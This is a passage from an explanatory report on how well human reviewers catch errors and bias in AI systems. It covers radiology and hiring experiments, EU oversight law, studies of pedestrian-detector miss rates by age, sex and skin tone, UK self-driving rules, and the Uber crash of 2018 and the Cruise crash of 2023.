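Reviewers can also go wrong by trusting the software too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with software predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The software used only the X-ray. The researchers scored the radiologists' readings against the pooled opinion of five specialists.

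The software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their readings on average. The predictions improved readings when they ruled out a disease with high confidence and worsened them when they were uncertain. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

To explain this, the researchers modelled how a radiologist revises an opinion on seeing a prediction. In simplified form:

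log(odds after) = b × (strength of the software's evidence) + d × log(odds before)

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The strength of the evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the prediction is when the disease is present than when it is absent. Ideally, b and d both equal 1. A radiologist's b is above 1 if they give the software too much weight (automation bias) and below 1 if they give it too little ("automation neglect"). The radiologists' d was close to 1 and their b was lower, so on the whole they underweighted the software.

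The radiologists also treated the software's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put the odds of pneumonia at 2 to 1, and the software then gives a prediction that is twice as likely when pneumonia is present as when it is absent. A radiologist who treats this as new evidence will move to 4 to 1. But if the prediction depends entirely on the same shadow, the odds should stay at 2 to 1.

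Agarwal and colleagues studied average performance, but this double counting could also affect bias. If an image misleads both the doctor and the software, as with some patients' blurred retinal photographs, the software's agreement will make the doctor more confident in the shared mistake. The researchers conclude that a case should usually go either to a radiologist or to the software, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the software's prediction. A hospital that followed this advice would run a partly autonomous system, in which the software's confident errors could again be concentrated in one group.

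*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, also found automation neglect. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the same research programme on 15 diagnostic tasks and found that inaccurate AI predictions made their readings worse. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit from the software, so a hospital can't assume that its most senior staff will be its best reviewers.

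Reviewers' behaviour also changes over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have become less careful, and the rejection rate alone can't show which. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but few errors of this kind would affect it.

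The same study found that some radiologists rejected half the clots the software flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them, so how much review protects patients depends on which radiologist is on duty. In other settings, reliance on software has fallen over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. The share of errors reviewers catch when a system is introduced may therefore differ from the share they catch a year later.

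### Reviewers with preferences of their own

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct discrimination when they know about it (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no advice, while others saw grades from either a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and warned them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

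Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, which was discriminatory. They had favoured women and Germans when deciding without a model, but favoured men when using the generic model. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women, but their bias over nationality remained.

Gaudeul and colleagues do not attribute this to automation bias, because participants often went against the advice. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. These overrides probably reduced the effect of the generic model's strong bias toward men, so women may have fared better than if the model had decided alone. But participants overrode the fair model just as freely, partly to suit their own preferences.

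Judges' overrides can also be biased. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which race helped predict when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. Black defendants received longer sentences as a result, which suggests that the judges' own bias caused some of the departures.

Human review reduced bias in a study of recruiters. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares shortlists on a measure of gender fairness for which higher scores are better. The software's recommendations scored at most 0.70 on their own and 0.79 after recruiters decided which to accept. Recruiters who searched without the software scored 0.81. The recruiters corrected most of the bias the software added, so removing them would have widened the gender gap. The different results for recruiters and for the Joint Research Centre's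 participants suggest that the effect of review depends heavily on who the reviewers are and what they prefer.

Working with a biased system may also change those preferences. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad. The first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

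New participants then judged each array, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before working with the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, 61% of their first answers, given before they saw the network's, were "more sad". People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift.

Judging faces at a glance is very different from diagnosing disease, and accurate systems improved people's judgments in these experiments. But a doctor who has used biased software for months may no longer judge cases independently. The clinic might not notice, because the doctor would disagree with the software less often, which would look like a sign that the software is working well.

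### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should reject it. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment accepted false alarms. A doctor screening patients may instead miss a disease because the software raised no alarm. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* argues that medicine is particularly vulnerable because people tend to see diagnosis and image classification as objective tasks at which software is accurate.

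This can be true even though the radiologists gave the software too little weight. A person who distrusts software in general can still accept its mistakes, because they may not know which outputs are wrong. If a program makes yes-or-no decisions and gets 10 in every 100 wrong, a reviewer who overturns 10 of those 100 at random will, on average, correct 1 error and create 9 new ones, leaving 18. To reduce errors, a reviewer has to reject wrong outputs at a much higher rate than right ones.

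*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. If a system's least accurate recommendations were about a minority group, monitors who behaved this way would protect that group the least.

Often the reviewer has no independent information. A doctor who sees only the photograph the software classified can apply different training, but can't ask about symptoms or feel the lump. In the skin-disease experiment, doctors who already had the right diagnosis kept it, while those who did not were easier to mislead, which suggests that much depends on that training.

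Lack of time should make all this worse, although the evidence is thinner. The radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied had no time limit and spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient, but hospital staff may face time limits. After the embolism software arrived, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, though Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that the speed of diagnosis remained stable. A heavier workload may tire reviewers even if they spend as long on each scan.

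A driverless car acts before its supervisor has formed a view, and the supervisor may have only a second or two to correct it. After many uneventful hours, a supervisor may stop watching, as the operator of an Uber car had before a fatal crash in 2018. Even an attentive supervisor is unlikely to know that the car detects some pedestrians less reliably than others, so they have no reason to take extra care around those people.

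### What makes review work

Reviewers are most useful when they have information the software lacks. Clinical history, which the software could not access, improved the radiologists' readings, while the software's predictions did not. This advantage may be unequal across groups. Patients who rarely see a doctor, or who do not share a language with the clinic's staff, will probably have thinner records, so reviewers will have less information for correcting errors.

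Forming a view before seeing the output also helps reviewers. The doctors in the skin-disease experiment did this, which may be one reason they so rarely gave up a correct diagnosis. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, participants who had already answered changed their minds in only a third of the cases where the network disagreed. But Agarwal and colleagues had 35 of their radiologists read each case without the software and then again with it, and found no sign that the order affected the quality of diagnosis. Making a first diagnosis without the software also takes doctors almost as much time as not using it at all, which removes much of the reason for buying it.

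Finally, reviewers need the authority to overrule the software and some idea of when to do so. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who said they would put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. They asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A clinic that wants its doctors to correct a known bias could tell them which patients the software works poorly for, and give them feedback on the cases where they overruled it.

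Small details of the screen can matter as much as formal authority. Groh and colleagues gave all doctors the same software and the same three buttons. One button made the software's suggestion the doctor's first choice, and for some doctors they moved it from the top to the bottom. This lowered the accuracy of assisted dermatologists' first choices by 12 percentage points, more than the 9 points they gained on average from the software. An experiment on one version of a product may therefore be a poor guide to how well human review works in the next.

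### European laws that rely on review

European Union law depends on people to catch unfair automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Solely automated decisions of this kind can use health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law.

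An organisation can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. In the 2023 Schufa case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. On the same reasoning, a diagnosis that a clinician approves without checking might count as automated. The experiments suggest that it will be difficult to distinguish automated decisions from human ones, since even clinicians who check carefully can be swayed by a prediction.

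Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. The degree of oversight depends on the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, so the article does not generally require a person to approve each output. An autonomous diagnostic program could in principle comply through some form of retrospective review.

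As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. Amendments in 2026 postponed them; the European Commission had proposed August 2028 at the latest. Article 14 does not apply directly to driverless cars. Regulators approve vehicle models before sale under a separate EU law, and the Act requires only that future rules under that law take the Act's requirements into account.

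The European Commission (2025), summarizing an experiment by its Joint Research Centre, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Green argues that requiring oversight can therefore do harm, because it gives agencies and vendors a false sense of security and lets them adopt systems whose flaws might otherwise have ruled them out. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the employee who approved the output instead of on those who built or bought the system.

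Before an agency adopted an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would also have a chance to review and reject the plan. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, more modestly proposes keeping the EU's oversight requirement but making organisations test their oversight.

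The strength of Green's criticism depends on what would happen without the rule. If a hospital would have rejected a biased program but accepts it because a doctor will check the results, the rule has made things worse. If the hospital would have used the program anyway, even a poor reviewer may be better than none. The evidence that people fail as overseers is also too mixed to fully support Green's argument. The recruiters made the software's shortlists fairer, and in child protection, people working with an algorithm produced smaller disparities than the algorithm would have alone. The demand for testing is therefore more persuasive than a general rejection of oversight.

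Defenders of oversight also reply that it has purposes beyond catching errors. *Better Together?*, a legal article on the AI Act (not the child-protection study of the same name), treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, along with equal treatment and the absence of bias. On this view, someone should be answerable for a decision even if a machine would have made it just as accurately.

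*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two conditions for meaningful human control. The system's behaviour must respond to a person's reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A signature alone does not make someone answerable in this sense. A doctor who approves hundreds of reports a day without time to examine them arguably meets neither condition. A manufacturer that accepts liability for an autonomous system might meet the second one better, because it knows how the system works and can change it.

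Human review also lets people contest a decision. Someone refused a loan can ask a person at the bank to look again, and that person only has to take the complaint seriously, not catch every error in the system. This works less well for diagnosis, because a patient whom the software has wrongly cleared has no reason to complain. If the software misses disease more often in one group, the patients in that group whose disease it missed are the least likely to ask for a second look.

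## Pedestrian detectors tested by age, skin tone and sex

A driverless car has no driver to spot a person in the road whom its software misses. Since 2019, researchers have run pedestrian detectors, the programs that find people in camera images, on photographs of streets to test whether the software misses some groups more often than others.

### What counts as a miss

A pedestrian detector takes one image and draws a box around each thing it classifies as a person. It gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold the developer sets. In a car, later stages of the software link the remaining boxes from one image to the next, predict where each person is going and decide whether to brake.

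Researchers test a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. They divide the area that both boxes cover by the area that at least one of them covers, a measure called intersection over union. If the result is above 50%, the pedestrian counts as detected. If the detector's box is the right size but sits a third of its width too far to the left, the two boxes share two-thirds of a box and together cover four-thirds. That gives 50%, so the pedestrian counts as missed. Some pedestrians therefore count as missed even though the detector drew a box in nearly the right place. The rule affects small figures most, because a third of their width may be only a few pixels.

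The miss rate also depends heavily on the confidence threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), YOLOv12-S, a fast general-purpose detector, missed 6% of pedestrians with no threshold, 31% at a threshold of 0.5 and 62% at 0.75. With a low threshold, a detector finds more people but also raises more false alarms, which can make a car brake unnecessarily. Tests of fairness mostly compare miss rates, because a false alarm involves no actual person and so can't be classified by age or sex.

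### The first tests

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, used photographs taken from cars in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They and paid online workers classified the pedestrians as having lighter or darker skin using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to the sun. They kept only pedestrians who appeared large in the images, because nobody could label the small ones consistently. The test set contained 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin.

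The researchers scored eight ready-made models on average precision, which rises when a detector finds more people and falls when it raises more false alarms. When the box a model drew around a person had to overlap the true one by 75%, the models averaged 67.1 out of 100 on lighter-skinned people and 55.9 on darker-skinned people. At the usual 50%, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The models therefore found both groups about equally well but drew looser boxes around darker-skinned people. A loose box can cause a car to miscalculate where someone is standing, but this is much less dangerous than not detecting the person.

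Even the larger gap was uncertain. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on 100 people could be wrong by up to 17 points, and that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians. The gap did persist when they excluded partly hidden people. The training photographs contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people, so the researchers tried giving errors on darker-skinned people three times the weight during training. This raised the strict score for both groups, from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker skin and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter skin.

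Later that year, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared published results from 33 detection methods on an older collection of street photographs. All of the 24 most accurate methods missed children more often than adults. On average, the miss rate for children was 7 percentage points higher, or 1.4 times the rate for adults. Most methods also missed women slightly more often than men, but that difference was not statistically significant. Only about 40 of the 589 pedestrians were children, and one person did all the labelling. Just two of the methods used deep neural networks, which have since become the dominant approach.

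The most accurate method in Brandão's comparison missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it still detected more children than the next-best method. A manufacturer that rejected it for its unequal results and chose the next-best method would have put more children at risk.

### Eight detectors on four datasets

The largest test by age and sex is *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested eight deep-learning detectors, four that find many kinds of object and four that specialise in pedestrians. They used 8,311 images from four datasets, taken from cars in European and American cities. Two people labelled each pedestrian's apparent sex and age by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. This produced 16,070 labels for sex and 20,115 for age, but only 591 of the age labels were for children. For skin tone, the team reused 3,513 labels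 from Wilson and colleagues. To keep the labels reliable, they left out people who were largely hidden or less than 50 pixels tall.

Every detector missed children significantly more often than adults. The gaps and ratios below follow from the miss rates that Li and colleagues report.

| Detector | Miss rate, adults | Miss rate, children | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
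| Faster R-CNN (general) | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX (general) | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet (general) | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 | 3.1 |
| MGAN (specialist) | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| ALFNet (specialist) | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| CSP (specialist) | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet (specialist) | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

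The specialist detectors look fairest on both measures only because they missed so many adults. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN were the most likely to detect a child, yet they missed children about five times as often as adults. If detectors keep improving in this way, the ratio of the children's miss rate to the adults' may grow even as children become safer.

Size explains much of the gap between children and adults. Children take up less of the image, and Li and colleagues found that the pedestrians the detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes. Brandão suggests other reasons why children may be harder to recognise: they run, play and bend down more than adults, and there are fewer of them in the training photographs, partly because they are at school during the day.

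The average miss rate rose from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night for adults, and from 41.3% to 63.2% for children. The gap between children and adults widened from 22.5 to 25.5 percentage points, although the ratio of their miss rates fell from 2.2 to 1.7. Both gaps are larger than the overall gap of 20.1 points because about a quarter of the adults but only an eighth of the children were photographed at night, when misses were more common. The overall gap therefore understates how much worse the detectors did on children than on adults in the same light. However, the night-time sample included only about 70 children.

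The gap between men and women appeared only at night. By day, the detectors missed 17.2% of men and 17.3% of women. At night they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women, a statistically significant difference, and all eight did worse on women. The detectors also did worse on women when contrast between objects in the image was low, which may partly explain the gap at night. Rain raised miss rates in every group but had little effect on the differences between them.

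### How the skin-tone gap disappeared

In the first version of their study, released in August 2023, Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. Newspapers and technology sites around the world covered the result. In later versions, the difference was 0.44 points in the opposite direction, with average miss rates of 30.2% for light skin and 29.7% for dark skin.

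The results for each detector in dry weather show where the change came from.

| Detector | Earlier version (light, dark) | Later version (light, dark) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5%, 33.7% | 4.2%, 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8%, 33.2% | 6.6%, 3.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.7%, 3.0% | 4.6%, 2.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.0%, 2.8% | 3.9%, 2.6% |
| ALFNet | 34.7%, 37.0% | 34.9%, 36.9% |
| CSP | 52.9%, 57.1% | 53.1%, 57.0% |
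| MGAN | 44.5%, 47.9% | 44.7%, 47.8% |
| PRNet | 51.6%, 53.0% | 52.0%, 52.9% |

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced nearly all of the original gap. They missed about a third of dark-skinned pedestrians in the earlier version and less than 4% in the later one. The other six missed dark-skinned people more often by an average of 1.2 percentage points in the earlier version and 1.1 in the later one.

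The researchers may have replaced weaker models, since the later version uses large and accurate variants of the general detectors. But a better model should miss fewer people in both groups, and the miss rates for light-skinned people fell by only about 2 points. It seems at least as likely that a fault in the first run happened to affect images of dark-skinned people. In either case, the 7.52-point gap came from two models, and a second run did not reproduce it.

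The average difference between skin tones is close to zero, but individual detectors still treat the groups differently. Across all conditions in the later version, the four general detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points. Three of the four specialists missed dark-skinned people more often, by similar amounts. RetinaNet now misses 8.3% of light-skinned pedestrians and 4.4% of dark-skinned ones. A manufacturer would still need to test the model it intends to use.

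The original claim still appears in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems*, describes the detectors as significantly less accurate for dark-skinned people, especially in low light. An AI program wrote that summary from press reports of August 2023.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues make a similar mistake with the older study, by Wilson and colleagues, which they cite for a score 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light. In the 2019 results, 2.8 points is the gap for one model across all times of day. At night the same model did better on darker-skinned people, although there were only 15 of them.

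### Posture, hidden legs and disability

Characteristics other than age, sex and skin tone also affect detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested five specialist detectors and three versions of YOLOv12 on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. They worked out each person's posture automatically from the marked positions of their joints, which allowed a far larger sample than labelling by hand.

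With a threshold of 0.25, hiding a lower-body joint raised the miss rate by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 12 for an upper-body joint and 5 for part of the head. Parked cars often hide an adult's legs, and may hide most of a small child. The miss rate was also 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind. This matters because someone crossing in front of a car is usually side-on to it. People standing with their legs together were missed 6.8 points more often than people in mid-stride. These differences remained when the researchers looked only at the larger figures, so small size was not the cause.

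Extra training on pedestrian images reduced YOLOv12-S's bias related to leg and arm position but widened the gap between side and back views from 3.7 points to 7.9. Anyone who fixes one such difference therefore needs to check the others again.

None of these studies labelled wheelchair users, who sit lower than most adults stand and have a different outline. Results for people on foot are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector finds wheelchair users.

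*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did include wheelchair users and other disabled people, but it tested what a system decides after detecting a pedestrian. Some developers want general-purpose language models to help cars make such decisions. The researchers took 3,157 written descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross, added a detail such as "blind" or "female" to otherwise identical text, and asked four language models whether the car should stop.

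Three of the four models almost always stopped for pedestrians. The fourth, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose sex was not given, 61% of those described as female and 10% of those described as paralysed. Every model stopped least often for this last group, and disability was the most consistent source of bias across the models. The experiment used mostly small models that could run inside a car, but a real car would not receive a written label for each pedestrian. The results therefore show a risk in one design and do not measure how cars on the road behave.

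Human drivers are biased too. Yoldas and colleagues cite American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. A car that yielded equally to everyone it detected would remove that inequality, even if its detector were imperfect.

### From a missed frame to a collision

A miss rate applies to single images, or frames, but a car takes many frames of the same person as it approaches. Suppose a detector misses 30% of adults and 50% of children in each frame, a gap close to the average that Li and colleagues found. If the car takes about ten frames a second, the number of people the detector misses in all ten depends on whether its misses are independent from one frame to the next.

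If a detector's ten attempts in one second are independent, the chance of missing an adult every time is 0.3 to the power of 10, or about 6 in a million. For a child it is 0.5 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 1,000. The child is about 165 times as likely to go undetected for the whole second, although both risks are tiny.

Real misses are not independent, because a child in dark clothes who is half hidden by a van in one frame will look almost the same a tenth of a second later. If the detector missed exactly the same people in every frame, the miss rates would stay at 30% and 50%. The truth probably lies between that extreme and full independence. The middle row of the table assumes that the detector never finds 2% of adults and 6% of children, and misses the rest independently at rates that keep the totals at 30% and 50% per frame.

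| Assumption about misses | Missed in all ten frames (adults, children) | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0006%, 0.1% | 0.1 points | 165 |
| 2% of adults and 6% of children never found | 2%, 6% | 4 points | 3 |
| Same people missed every time | 30%, 50% | 20 points | 1.7 |

The figure of 165 therefore illustrates how far a modest difference could multiply at most, and is not a forecast of injuries. In the middle row, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from people the detector never finds. Researchers can't tell how many of these people there are from tests on separate photographs. They would need video in which they could follow each pedestrian from frame to frame.

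A detector that is equally safe for adults and children on a slow street could be much more dangerous for children on a faster road, because a child has to be closer to the camera to appear as large as an adult. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. If a detector first recognises an adult 1.7 metres tall at 40 metres, a child 1.1 metres tall will appear the same size only at 26 metres. Hard braking from 50 km/h on a dry road takes about 14 metres, so the car could stop for either of them if it reacted promptly. From 70 km/h it takes about 27 metres, so the car could stop for the adult but would hit the child.

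### Research models and robotaxis

These results do not apply directly to the robotaxis now carrying passengers. The researchers tested publicly available models, some of which missed more than a third of adults in clear view. Companies train their own detectors on far more driving data and rarely let outsiders test them.

Most robotaxis also carry lidar, which measures distance and shape by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar, which does something similar with radio waves. Lidar works in the dark, so it might well reduce women's disadvantage in night-time photographs. It can also detect an object in the road without classifying it as a person, and a car can brake for an object it hasn't identified. This safeguard depends on the car's software. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 detected her but failed to classify her correctly.

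A second sensor could narrow the gap between groups' miss rates but increase their ratio, as could a second, independent program reading a medical scan. A child reflects fewer laser pulses than an adult at the same distance, so lidar may have some of the same difficulty as cameras in detecting children. Brandão warns that unrepresentative training data can affect lidar too. All the detection studies described here used camera images, so they apply more directly to cars that rely on cameras alone.

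None of these studies measured how often a driver would have noticed the pedestrians the software missed, so they can't show whether removing the driver makes the inequality worse. Drivers may recognise children more easily than software does, because they can infer from a ball or a school gate that a child is near, but they may also miss pedestrians while looking at their phones.

### Rules on testing by group

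The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be capable of travelling safely and legally before the government authorises it. A statement of safety principles will guide that decision. According to *Automated vehicles*, a Department for Transport consultation paper published in June 2026, the Act sets two aims for the statement. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and they should improve road safety in Great Britain overall.

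Both aims concern overall safety, and neither explicitly requires separate results for different groups of pedestrians. A fleet that greatly reduced injuries to adults but slightly increased injuries to children could still improve road safety overall. The evidence the department cites for automated driving is also an overall figure, Waymo's claim that its cars have 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do.

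The government could still ask for a breakdown. The department bases its draft on behaviours that a vehicle can demonstrate in a test, including perceiving hazards and interacting with other road users. The draft has ten principles, according to the law firm CMS in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026. Manufacturers will also have to satisfy a United Nations regulation, which the department expected in early 2027 if countries adopted it. The regulation's general standard is again a competent and careful human driver.

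Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted the principles to consider vulnerable road users explicitly. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary with the same title as the consultation paper, counts 80 responses, including 11 from safety and road-user groups and none from a disability group. *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May on a separate consultation, reports the department's view that the safety of automated vehicles must not come at the expense of vulnerable road users. This makes the department's intent clear but sets no limit on how many children a manufacturer's detector is allowed to miss.

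The Act also requires the government to assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year. In the early years, there will probably be too few collisions with children or wheelchair users to show a difference between groups. Detection results would show it sooner if the government asked manufacturers to report them by group.

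## Two pedestrian crashes: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Investigators have reconstructed two American crashes in enough detail to suggest what difference a person in the car could have made. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car with a human supervisor killed a woman who was crossing the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about six metres.

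### Tempe: a car with a supervisor

The Uber car was a modified Volvo that drove itself on mapped routes. An employee in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, the car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) when a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across its side of the road, where there was no crosswalk. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

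| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and moving along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
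| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; recognised an emergency but held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop, but the software failed to work out what she was and where she was going. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to follow the lane. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it assumed they would stay where they were. Whenever it changed her classification, it ignored her past positions. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of different objects, each either standing still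 or moving along the next lane.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could sometimes predict that such a person would cross, but only from their observed movement, and only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would slow the car gradually and rely on the operator to intervene.

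About six seconds before the impact, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

### Could the supervisor have prevented it?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. The car came out of a bend about 74 metres from the point of impact, as the woman was entering the next lane. It needed about 22 metres to stop at the braking rate police measured there, so a driver who noticed her as the car left the bend would have had about 2.6 seconds before having to brake.

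In an analysis that Cruise (2024) released after the San Francisco crash, the engineering firm Exponent estimates that drivers typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. The Uber operator would have stopped in time if she had reacted in two seconds, but with a three-second reaction she would still have hit the woman, at about 27 mph.

It may have been unrealistic for Uber to expect the operator to stay attentive. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. According to the NTSB, research consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and worse when failures are rare. The agency had already found driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of two crashes involving Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

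Better software can therefore make its supervisors less useful. Suppose a system makes 10 dangerous errors per million miles and supervisors catch 90% of them, leaving one uncaught. If an upgrade cuts the errors to two but the supervisors become less alert and catch only half, one still goes uncaught.

The operator was watching television at the wheel, which is much more serious than a lapse of attention and broke Uber's rules. Uber checked its in-car video infrequently, but in less than a year it had caught 18 operators violating its phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car, who could have watched the road and whose presence reminded the first operator to do the same.

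When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. These measures should help people catch more of the software's errors, but a company must pay for them on every trip.

The Volvo's own emergency braking system might have protected the woman better than a second person. Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because its radar and the radar of Uber's system could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a British research group's track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the system also either avoided the collision or greatly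 reduced the car's speed.

### San Francisco: a car without one

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking.

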